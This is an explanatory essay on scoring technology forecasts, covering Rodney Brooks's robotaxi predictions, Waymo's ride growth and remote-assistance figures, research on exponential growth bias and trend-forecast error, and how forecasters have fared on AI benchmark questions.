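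### Why a "no earlier than" date is hard to get wrong

A NET date is wrong only if the event happens before that date. Suppose that in 2018 one person privately expected robotaxis in ten cities in 2026, another expected them in 2045, and a third thought they would never come. All three could have written "NET 2025", and their predictions would now be correct, although two of them were badly wrong about the technology.

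The electric car prediction is an example of this. Enthusiasts told Brooks in 2018 that his date for electric cars reaching 30% of sales, NET 2027, was far too pessimistic. He gets full marks for it, yet he now calls the date "probably wildly optimistic" because sales are nowhere near 30%. Under his scoring, a forecast can be many years too early and still count as a success. Brooks recognized the problem in 2020, when he wrote that he might eventually use pale blue for NET predictions that still hadn't come true years after their date.

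Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called himself "technically correct" about reserved lanes for driverless cars, but added that he had expected the cars to get onto motorways safely by using such lanes, and that nobody seemed to be working on them. He had expected cities to be rebuilt around the cars first, and a taxi that could stop anywhere to come only after that, in 2032 or later. Waymo put its cars on ordinary streets among human drivers, and no city banned human drivers. Brooks was therefore right about the dates of the lanes and bans but wrong about the order of events, a mistake that can't be detected by checking a NET date.

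His predictions were still useful in 2018. GM was then promising driverless fleets in dense cities for 2019, and Musk had promised complete autonomy by the end of 2017. Brooks's date of "not before 2022" contradicted both promises, and it was right. A "no earlier than" (NET) date is informative mainly when most people expect something sooner.

Brooks gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score for his predictions. If we read each NET date as 90% confidence that the event wouldn't happen earlier, a well-calibrated forecaster would see about one event in ten happen early. The one overtaken date in the table is roughly consistent with that, although the later dates could still be overtaken.

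He has also made a few predictions that could fail in either direction. When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that no Teslas would be carrying paying passengers without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, had also doubted Musk's promise.

Brooks was much less successful in January 2026, when he wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab, its planned taxi with no steering wheel, was "years away from any realistic deployment". The Cybercab joined the fleet in Austin eight months later. Musk had missed every date for a decade, which was good reason to doubt his next one, but it was not strong evidence for Brooks's stronger claim that only Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, mattered in America.

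### The wider turn to doubt

By 2019, others in the industry had begun to voice doubts like Brooks's. That November, Ola Källenius, the head of Daimler, spoke of a "reality check" on self-driving cars. A year later, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division to Aurora and invest $400 million in the company.

The most quoted doubter was Chris Urmson, who had once hoped his son wouldn't need to take a driving test. In an April 2019 interview in The Verge, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he predicted "small-scale deployments in the next five years", followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Most people remember only the 30 to 50 years. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, took that figure from another writer's article and treated it as Urmson's estimate for driverless cars in general. When a reader supplied the full sentence, Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5.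 Urmson hadn't said so, and later in the same interview he spoke of Levels 4 and 5 together as the vehicles that would change transport.

The neglected half of Urmson's forecast, small-scale deployment within five years, was accurate. According to Slashdot, he told Slate that small-scale meant "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles". Waymo had about 600 vehicles in 2020 and about 2,000 in August 2025, so its fleet was in that range when the five years ended in 2024. But the reader who corrected Brooks also quoted a March 2019 interview in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, which was far too high. The forecast's longer period, 30 to 50 years, won't end until 2049 at the earliest.

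Opinion reached its lowest point in October 2022, when a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story reported that the industry had spent about $100 billion and was going nowhere. According to Transport Topics' *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated*, Anthony Levandowski, one of the first engineers on Google's project, argued in the story that simpler uses were the way forward for the foreseeable future. By then he ran a company that made self-driving trucks for industrial sites, so he had a commercial reason to say this, just as the optimists had reasons to name early dates. Oreskovic (2022) wrote in Fortune's *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* that the whole technology was in for a hard time.

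Then Argo AI closed. It had started in 2017 with a $1 billion investment and was supposed to supply Ford's driverless car for 2021. Its two main backers, Ford and Volkswagen, absorbed its parts, and Lyft lost nearly $136 million on its stake, as Futuresin's *Google still Owns the Robo-Taxi Future* (2022) reports. The same week, Etherington (2022) wrote in *It’s time to admit self-driving cars aren’t going to happen*, on the technology site TechCrunch, that he had been very optimistic but the evidence had changed his mind.

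The headlines were wrong, and "going nowhere" was wrong even at the time, because Waymo was selling driverless rides around Phoenix and Cruise was selling them in San Francisco at night. The claims in the articles were more careful. Etherington explained that self-driving wouldn't reach "omnipresent scale" within "our lifetimes". That is close to one of Brooks's NIML predictions, and nobody will be able to judge it for decades unless the cars spread everywhere first.

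Cruise soon gave the doubters more evidence. It had about 600 vehicles in 2023, and investors had once valued it at $30 billion. GM suspended its service after a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian that October, and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Between those two events, Naked Capitalism's *Self Driving Cars Hit the Wall* (2023) quoted the transport writer Christian Wolmar as saying that driverless cars had been AI's greatest test and that it had "failed miserably". Within a year or so, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that Brooks conceded looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032.

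Cruise's end supports the doubters' claim that most of the companies would fail. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, an essay from late 2025, lists many that were sold, closed or changed direction, including Voyage, Drive.ai, Ghost Locomotion, Lyft's own division and Apple's car project. But a high failure rate among companies is much weaker evidence about whether the technology will arrive. Suppose ten companies each have a 15% chance of building a working service, and their chances are independent. On average 8.5 of them fail, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The companies were all working on the same problem, so their chances weren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, it was quite likely in 2022 that at least one company would succeed, although the news reported many failures.

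The same essay makes the opposite mistake about Tesla. Its author, once excited about Tesla's plan to rely on huge amounts of driving data, concluded that the plan "turns out not to have worked". A year later, Tesla was running cars with no supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas.

### The people who help the cars

Brooks refuses to call Waymo's service driverless mainly because people help the cars remotely. If a car can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and request help, and a remote worker picks the lane or draws a path for it to follow. In Brooks's example, a worker sees that the power is out and tells the car to ignore the missing green light. Waymo also has staff who answer passengers' calls, and it pays gig workers about $20 for tasks like closing a door that someone left open.

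Andrej Karpathy made the same complaint in 2025. He said of the drivers that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

Figures from California's regulator now make it possible to check how much help the cars need. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles in the state over those three months, which works out as follows:

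- about 4 stops per 100 rides
- 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles
- about 1,760 stops a day

In January, Brooks had written that the cars were believed to need a remote human "every few miles". The official count covers stops, so it may leave out cases where a remote human advised a car that kept moving. If it leaves out few of these, the rate he gave was about fifty times too high.

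Brooks's view of the trend was better supported. One of his new predictions for the decade to 2036 is that the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis make money. Hubbard found that the rate per mile was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are weak evidence of a trend, but a company that hopes to grow cheaply would want the rate to fall. The rate matters more because 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger, and cars are just as likely to get stuck on those miles.

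Waymo doesn't publish what the help costs, so the cost is harder to estimate. If each stop takes a worker five minutes and the cars average 15 miles per hour, workers would have spent about 13,500 hours on stops during the quarter, while the cars spent 2.2 million hours on the road. At one hour of help for every 165 hours of driving, the help would cost a tiny fraction of what it would cost to put a driver in each car.

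The average is misleading, though, because Waymo has to staff for bad days. On 20 December 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that they piled up. Stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions until the company paused the service. Waymo has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can handle more dark signals without human confirmation.

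Brooks points out that a taxi driver would have handled all this without calling anyone. He worries that an earthquake would be worse, since it could knock out the mobile network that remote help relies on. The power cut is good evidence that the service still depended on people, but weaker evidence that people were doing the driving, because the cars got through most of those junctions.

### How the definition changes the score

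Brooks says Waymo's cars fall short of Level 4 because they rely on remote help. But the SAE standard allows a Level 4 car to take remote advice and to operate only in certain areas.

His own definition was stricter from early on. In January 2019, before any such service existed, he wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That rules out Waymo only if telling a car which lane to use counts as operating it. In January 2021 he published a list of questions for reporters to ask, such as whether a remote worker could command the car to stop, whether a second car followed behind, and whether passengers could get out wherever they liked. These questions would have worked well as resolution criteria, but he published them three years after the predictions.

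| What counts as driverless | One major city, fixed stops (NET 2022) | Ten cities (NET 2025) | One major city, stops anywhere (NET 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the car, remote advice allowed | Correct, February 2022 | Correct, February 2026 | Wrong, 2024 |
| No remote help of any kind | Correct, hasn't happened | Correct, hasn't happened | Correct so far |

The dispute therefore affects only one of these three grades. In January 2025, when a service much like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032 was already running, Brooks introduced a category called "hemming and hawing". He uses it for things that look like what he predicted but don't work the way everyone had expected. He is honest in saying that the case is awkward, but a forecaster who can add a category after the event will seldom have to record a miss.

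Brooks has better defences than the argument about remote staff. His original prediction required a viable business and a taxi with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. He put Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year in January 2026, but that figure isn't enough to tell whether the service covers its costs. In 2023 he thought self-driving taxis were still "decades away from profitability", as Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* reports. If either condition is decisive, NET 2032 may yet turn out to be correct. It would still have misled anyone in 2018 who used it to guess when they could hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco.

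The strict definition, under which Brooks avoids his worst miss, also makes the optimists look worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives and others had made by 2017, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true yet. GM's promise of driverless fleets in dense cities came true 26 months late if remote help is allowed, but otherwise it never came true.

In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the rule for the 50-city prediction so that services with remote help would count as long as nobody sat in the front seats. This made the prediction easier to prove wrong, but he still expected to be right. He didn't apply the relaxed rule to his NET 2032 prediction, which would have counted as wrong under it.

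## Waymo's growth since 2023 and why compounding is misjudged

In May 2023, seven months after a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story reported that the self-driving industry was going nowhere, Waymo announced that it was giving the public more than 10,000 rides a week, or about one a minute, nearly all in Phoenix and San Francisco. The service was easy to dismiss at that size. If rides averaged four miles, they made up under a millionth of the miles Americans drive. Less than three years later, Waymo was giving 500,000 rides a week.

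### From 10,000 rides a week to 500,000

Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, publish ride figures irregularly and in round numbers. The last column of the table shows the doubling time, which is how long rides would take to double at the average growth rate since the previous figure.

| Date of the figure | Rides a week | Months since the previous figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | | |
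| May 2024 | 50,000 | 12 | 5 months |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 8 | 6 months |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | "More than half a million" | 8 | Unknown |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Waymo's announcements. FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, lists the figures for April 2025 and March 2026. Alphabet's chief executive confirmed the March 2026 figure when he told investors that Waymo had passed 500,000 rides a week, "doubling in less than a year" (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*). The November figure is from Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

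The figures don't all cover the same kinds of rides. Some of the 2023 rides were free because California didn't yet let Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and Pichai didn't say whether all the "fully autonomous rides" he referred to were paid. These differences are tiny compared with a fiftyfold increase, which is 5.6 doublings in 35 months, or about one every six months.

Rounding matters more over short periods. In early February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, which could mean close to 400,000 or as many as 450,000. If the true number was close to 400,000, the doubling time fell from about 14 months before February to 5 months between then and late March, so growth accelerated sharply. If it was 450,000, the doubling time was 11 months throughout.

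Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, quotes Waymo as saying that it more than tripled its volume in 2025, to 15 million rides, and had given over 20 million in total. Fifteen million a year averages 288,000 a week, which is consistent with the weekly figures for April 2025 and February 2026 because it falls between them. Roughly three-quarters of all the rides Waymo had ever given took place in 2025.

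### Counting in doublings

If something grows at a steady percentage rate, the time it needs to grow from N to K is

time = doubling time × log₂(K ÷ N)

Growing from 50,000 rides a week to 1,000,000 is a twentyfold increase, which takes log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. A forecaster who started from Waymo's 50,000 in May 2024 would have expected a million rides a week in July 2026 if each doubling took six months (26 months in total), and in September 2028 if each took twelve (52 months). Waymo has since grown at close to each of these rates at different times, so either assumption would have been plausible.

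A yearly growth rate g can be converted with another formula:

doubling time in years = ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + g)

A quantity that grows 50% a year doubles in 1.71 years, or about 20.5 months. It takes less than two years because the second year's 50% applies to a larger number.

This arithmetic is a quick way to test a company's targets. In May 2026, the Miami Herald reported that Waymo aimed to pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo had reached 500,000 in late March, so it had about nine months to double. The target was ambitious but not absurd, since the previous doubling had taken eleven months and the same rate would bring Waymo to a million in late February 2027.

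In the year to May 2024, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week to 50,000. Someone who knew only that and expected it to add another 40,000 every year would have predicted about 125,000 rides a week for late March 2026. Someone who expected it to keep growing fivefold every year would have predicted about a million. The true figure was 500,000, which is four times the first forecast and half the second. The compounding forecast was proportionally closer, although fivefold growth was far too fast to last.

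### What experiments on compounding have found

People usually extend growth in a straight line, so they underestimate where steady percentage growth leads. Psychologists have known about this error, called exponential growth bias, since at least the 1970s. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to extend it by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and people had to predict its value five years later.

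Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who saw that the index had just risen by 93 and added 93 for each of the next five years would say 613, less than 3% of the right answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. People underestimated more when the series grew faster. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did daily experience with things that grow.

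*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) documents a similar error outside the laboratory. It uses national surveys that asked American households to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and paying for it in twelve monthly instalments. People estimated the total they would repay and the interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might answer 20%, since $200 is 20% of $1,000. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the buyer pays the loan off gradually and owes only about half of it on average. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. Households with a larger bias also borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households.

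That is good evidence that the bias affects real decisions, but the furniture question doesn't test compounding alone. Much of the gap between 20% and 35% comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks during the year. Stango and Zinman treat this as the same habit of replacing a curve with a straight line, which is plausible, but estimating a loan's interest rate is a different task from predicting how large something will become.

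In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele tested ways to help people judge exponential growth. Participants read about an outbreak with 974 cases, growing by 26% a day, and measures that would reduce the growth to 9% a day. After 30 days, the outbreak would reach about a million cases without the measures and about 13,000 with them. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the measures would prevent. They did better when the same growth was described as doubling every three days or every eight. They did better still when asked how much time the measures would gain before cases reached a million. The median participant correctly answered 50 days, since the ten doublings needed take 30 days at the faster rate and 80 at the slower one.

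Forecasters should think in doublings and ask when something will reach a given size. "Waymo will grow by 150% a year" and "Waymo will double every nine months" are nearly the same forecast, but the second is much easier to extend in your head.

None of these experiments shows that people are bad at predicting whether growth will continue, because the questions specified that it would. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to assume that nothing would stop the pollution, and the interest rate on a loan is fixed by contract. A participant who answered 2,000 because governments usually act on pollution before it becomes 150 times worse would have scored badly but might well have been right about the world. Similarly, someone who in 2023 wrongly expected Waymo to stay small may have had exponential growth bias, or may have compounded correctly but doubted that the growth would last.

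### The slowdown of 2026

By late 2026, people who doubted that Waymo's fast growth would last had better evidence. Alphabet's July report to investors mentioned Waymo's newest car, the Ojai, but gave no figure for weekly rides (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). FutureSearch notes that there was no figure in October either. In November, Waymo's spokesperson said it provided over half a million trips a week, a number that had barely changed in eight months.

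Companies like to announce round numbers, so the silence suggests that Waymo hadn't reached an impressive new one, though rides could still have been growing. FutureSearch estimated that the true number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, which implies a doubling time since March of between 16 months and nearly five years.

California publishes more precise figures, which Hubbard has analysed. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, its busiest month there so far.

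| Period | Rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 238,000 |
| April 2026 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | About 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | About 288,000 |
| September 2026 | About 357,000 |

The growth rate you get from this table depends heavily on which rows you compare. September's rides were 50% above those of a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. They were only 8% above April's peak, which implies nearly four years, but 24% above the average for July and August, which implies less than five months. Rides in the third quarter as a whole were 3% below the second quarter's, which would suggest that Waymo was shrinking.

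Hubbard reasonably prefers the comparison with the previous September. It avoids seasonal differences, and protests in Los Angeles had depressed rides in the summer of 2025 until about that month. But a yearly growth rate is slow to reflect a recent change. If rides had grown quickly until April and then stopped growing, the yearly rate would still be high.

The dip in July and August coincided with a break in Waymo's motorway rides, which it stopped in May after cars drove into construction zones and brought back gradually from late July. Regulation also held Waymo back. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reports that a state agency's late decision was stopping Waymo from expanding into more of California, and that Waymo couldn't yet charge passengers there for rides in its Ojai vehicle. The agency approved the expansion in mid-August. Motorway rides were interrupted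 again on 11 November, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways after three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo then suspended motorway rides everywhere, as Sataua reports.

Another explanation is that Waymo added cars faster than it found passengers. In California, it drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave fewer rides. The share of miles with no passenger on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, and miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. Hubbard points out that some of these cars may have been preparing for new areas, or in the wrong places while the motorway service was only partly back. All three explanations could be true at once, and these figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

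Empty driving also makes other measures of growth less reliable. In California, miles rose in a quarter when rides fell. This weakens FutureSearch's argument that Waymo must be giving many more rides because its driverless miles rose by about 50% between the second quarter and late November. Fleet size, which grew by only about 16% between June and November, is probably a better guide.

Estimates based on fleet size need care too. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimated that Waymo might be giving around 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week. This was scaled up from a figure of 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had just under a third of Waymo's cars. But California recorded only 1.53 million rides in its busiest month, including those in Los Angeles. The Bay Area and Los Angeles together had about 55% of the cars in Herger's list. If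 cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave about 650,000 rides a week in September. The true number is probably a little lower, since cars in newly opened cities tend to have fewer customers.

A forecast of fivefold growth every year would put Waymo's rides at about 2.9 million a week in November 2026, at least four times too many even on FutureSearch's highest estimate. The straight-line forecast of about 150,000 was roughly four times too low, so both forecasts missed by about the same factor.

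FutureSearch expects the next weekly figure from Waymo or Alphabet, early in 2027, to be about 650,000, with a 10% chance that it is below 510,000 and a 10% chance that it is above 880,000. This implies that Waymo had less than a 10% chance of reaching its target of a million.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Steady percentage growth must eventually end because a city has a limited number of journeys. It also becomes harder to supply, because doubling the number of rides means doubling the fleet if each car keeps giving the same number. Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to its recall filings. The next doubling would therefore require another 4,488 cars, and the next three doublings together would require over 31,000.

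New products therefore often follow an S-shaped curve. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as the product approaches some ceiling, and finally levels off. The simplest version is the logistic curve, on which the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = r × (1 − N ÷ C)

Here N is the present size, C is the ceiling, and r is the product's growth rate without a ceiling. The product grows at 99% of r when N is 1% of C, and at half of r when N is half of C.

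An example with invented ceilings shows why this is hard to use for forecasting. Three services each start at 10,000 rides a week and would grow fivefold a year if nothing limited them.

| Years since the start | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 49,800 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 202,000 | 244,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 558,000 | 1.1 million | 1.25 million |
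| 4 | 863,000 | 3.8 million | 6.25 million |

After one year, a company that rounds to the nearest 10,000 would announce 50,000 rides in all three cases. The ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but they have changed the number of rides by less than 4%, which is no more than a single rainy week could change it. After two years, the effect of the lower ceiling is beginning to show. By the time the difference is obvious, the service with the lower ceiling has already completed more than half of its growth.

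It is just as easy to infer a ceiling that doesn't exist. Waymo's doubling time went from about 6 months to about 11 between April 2025 and March 2026, so its growth rate fell by a little under half. With r set at the earlier rate and about 350,000 rides a week as a typical size for the period, the logistic formula gives a ceiling of around 780,000. Waymo may already be close to that, but the estimate is a poor reason to expect growth to stop. It assumes that the whole slowdown came from Waymo running out of customers, when some of it came from permits, the supply of cars or the time needed to open new cities.

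The ceiling can also move for reasons that a curve fitted to past rides doesn't account for. In August, California allowed Waymo to operate in 18 counties, up from the five it had reported on before. Lower fares could attract people who now drive themselves, while another serious crash could close a city to Waymo overnight.

Robotaxi growth could level off at widely different sizes. If Waymo gives 500,000 rides a week and they average 4.25 miles, as they did in California in the third quarter, its passengers travel about 110 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion, or 27,000 times as many. Reaching a tenth of all driving would take more than eleven more doublings, which is about ten years at 11 months each and nearly twenty at California's latest annual growth rate. It would also take about 12 million cars if each were no busier than today's. Robotaxis could stop growing long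 before that, perhaps when they have replaced most human taxi drivers in large cities, and Waymo's first few years would have looked the same.

Money may also limit Waymo's growth. Waymo is part of Alphabet's Other Bets division, which lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division's revenue rose by only 8%, to $372 million, although Waymo's rides in California rose by about half over the same period. Hong notes that Alphabet doesn't report Waymo separately, so weaker sales in the division's other businesses could explain much of that gap, and free rides in the Ojai could explain some of it. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can afford to keep growing for a while. Investors will want fares to cover more of the cost before they fund several more doublings.

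### How the error of a trend forecast grows

Psychologists' experiments assume that growth continues. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether it usually does, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made forecasts from past dates by assuming that the average percentage change in price over the previous six years would continue, then compared those forecasts with what happened. Forecasts of up to 20 years gave them 6,391 tests.

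Trends turned out to be fairly persistent, and the errors grew with time in a predictable way. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast is

K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The error is in the natural logarithm of the cost, so it measures how many times too high or too low the forecast was. K is the typical size of the random year-to-year changes around the trend, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term accounts for random shocks, which accumulate because a bad year leaves the cost higher from then on. The τ² ÷ m term accounts for error in estimating the trend from limited data, since a small mistake in a growth rate compounds every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from having the wrong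 growth rate.

With five yearly changes, the last bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

The real errors were larger than this version predicts, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years tended to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond added a number for this, θ, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. The variance of the forecast becomes

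K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ ÷ m + θ²) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)]

They applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They had 33 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price had been falling by 0.10 a year, or roughly 10%, and K was 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the calculation goes as follows:

1. τ + τ² ÷ m is 17 + 289 ÷ 33, or 25.8.
2. The square bracket is −1.26 + 2.62 × 25.8, or about 66.
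3. Multiplying by 0.15² ÷ 1.40 gives a variance of about 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03.
4. The expected fall in the logarithm is 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which gives a median price of $0.15.
5. A price as high as in 2013 would be 1.7 ÷ 1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the median, which has a probability of about 5%.

Farmer and Lafond give the same 5%. Repeating the calculation for nearer dates shows how the forecast widens.

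| Years ahead | Median price per watt | 95% range | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The top of the range is less than twice the bottom after one year and about 60 times the bottom after 17. Yet the forecaster becomes more confident over longer periods that the price will fall, because the expected drop grows faster than the error. A long trend can be good evidence about the direction of change but poor evidence about its timing. Ten years ahead, each end of the range is as far from the median as the trend would normally move in nearly 15 years. A forecaster who used this trend to predict when solar panels would reach $0.30 should therefore have allowed for an error of more than a decade.

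Technologies whose costs fell faster also had more erratic costs, so rapid progress didn't make forecasts more precise. On average, a technology that improved five times as fast as solar panels had yearly cost changes about four times as erratic as one improving at solar's rate.

These results probably make trend forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and whose cost experts had underestimated for decades by a factor of about three. Among the remaining technologies, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend when forecasting more than about a decade ahead.

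The formula comes from a study of costs, which can fall by 10% a year indefinitely without reaching zero. The number of rides in a city can't rise by 50% a year indefinitely, so the formula would understate the uncertainty about Waymo. It also can't be applied to Waymo's yearly growth yet, because it needs at least four yearly changes to estimate how erratic the growth is, and Waymo's figures since May 2023 provide only three.

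## Predictions of AI progress that can already be scored

Many forecasts of smaller steps in AI progress, such as a system's score on a test or the revenue of AI companies, can already be checked, though it is too early to check forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, more often than they have overestimated it. Their record on AI's effects in the wider world is more mixed.

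### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 shortly before the release of ChatGPT, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were superforecasters, people selected for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions. The others were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

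By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers reviewed them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
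| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Reach the gold-medal standard, as AI did in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Each of these low figures is presumably the probability forecasters gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. Calibrated forecasters find results surprisingly good about as often as surprisingly bad, so over many questions their probabilities should average 50%, not 100%.

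Four questions are a small sample. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 times. But the same advances in language models raised all four results, much as a single event decided all of Christiano's robotaxi bets. If we count the four as one observation, the chances are about 25% and 10%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so the superforecasters probably did underestimate AI progress, but the evidence that the experts did is much weaker.

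### Where the same tournament expected too much

The forecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

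The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. AI specialists may have understood their subject better than the superforecasters did. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly enough to match that optimism. Four results in AI are too few to tell which explanation is right.

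Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

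This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that trends in technology are fairly persistent. It is weaker evidence that a trend line would have predicted AI progress better than people did, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Someone who always predicts no change will be right about most unlikely events without any insight.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' scores and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Accurate forecasters included both very worried and hardly worried people.

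An older contest produced a similar mixture of errors. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers.

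AI researchers did better in a 2016 survey that asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. By then AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. So people don't always underestimate AI progress, and the large errors on benchmarks come mainly from later forecasts.

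### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions each month, so that its members build a track record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, whose answers the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. The experts disagree widely. About half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

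The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, in which a panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That is a bad miss, but a reader of the report pointed out that it involved few problems. The hard section had 15 problems at the time. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points, so the median forecast for 2026 meant solving about two, and a little luck could have changed the result noticeably.

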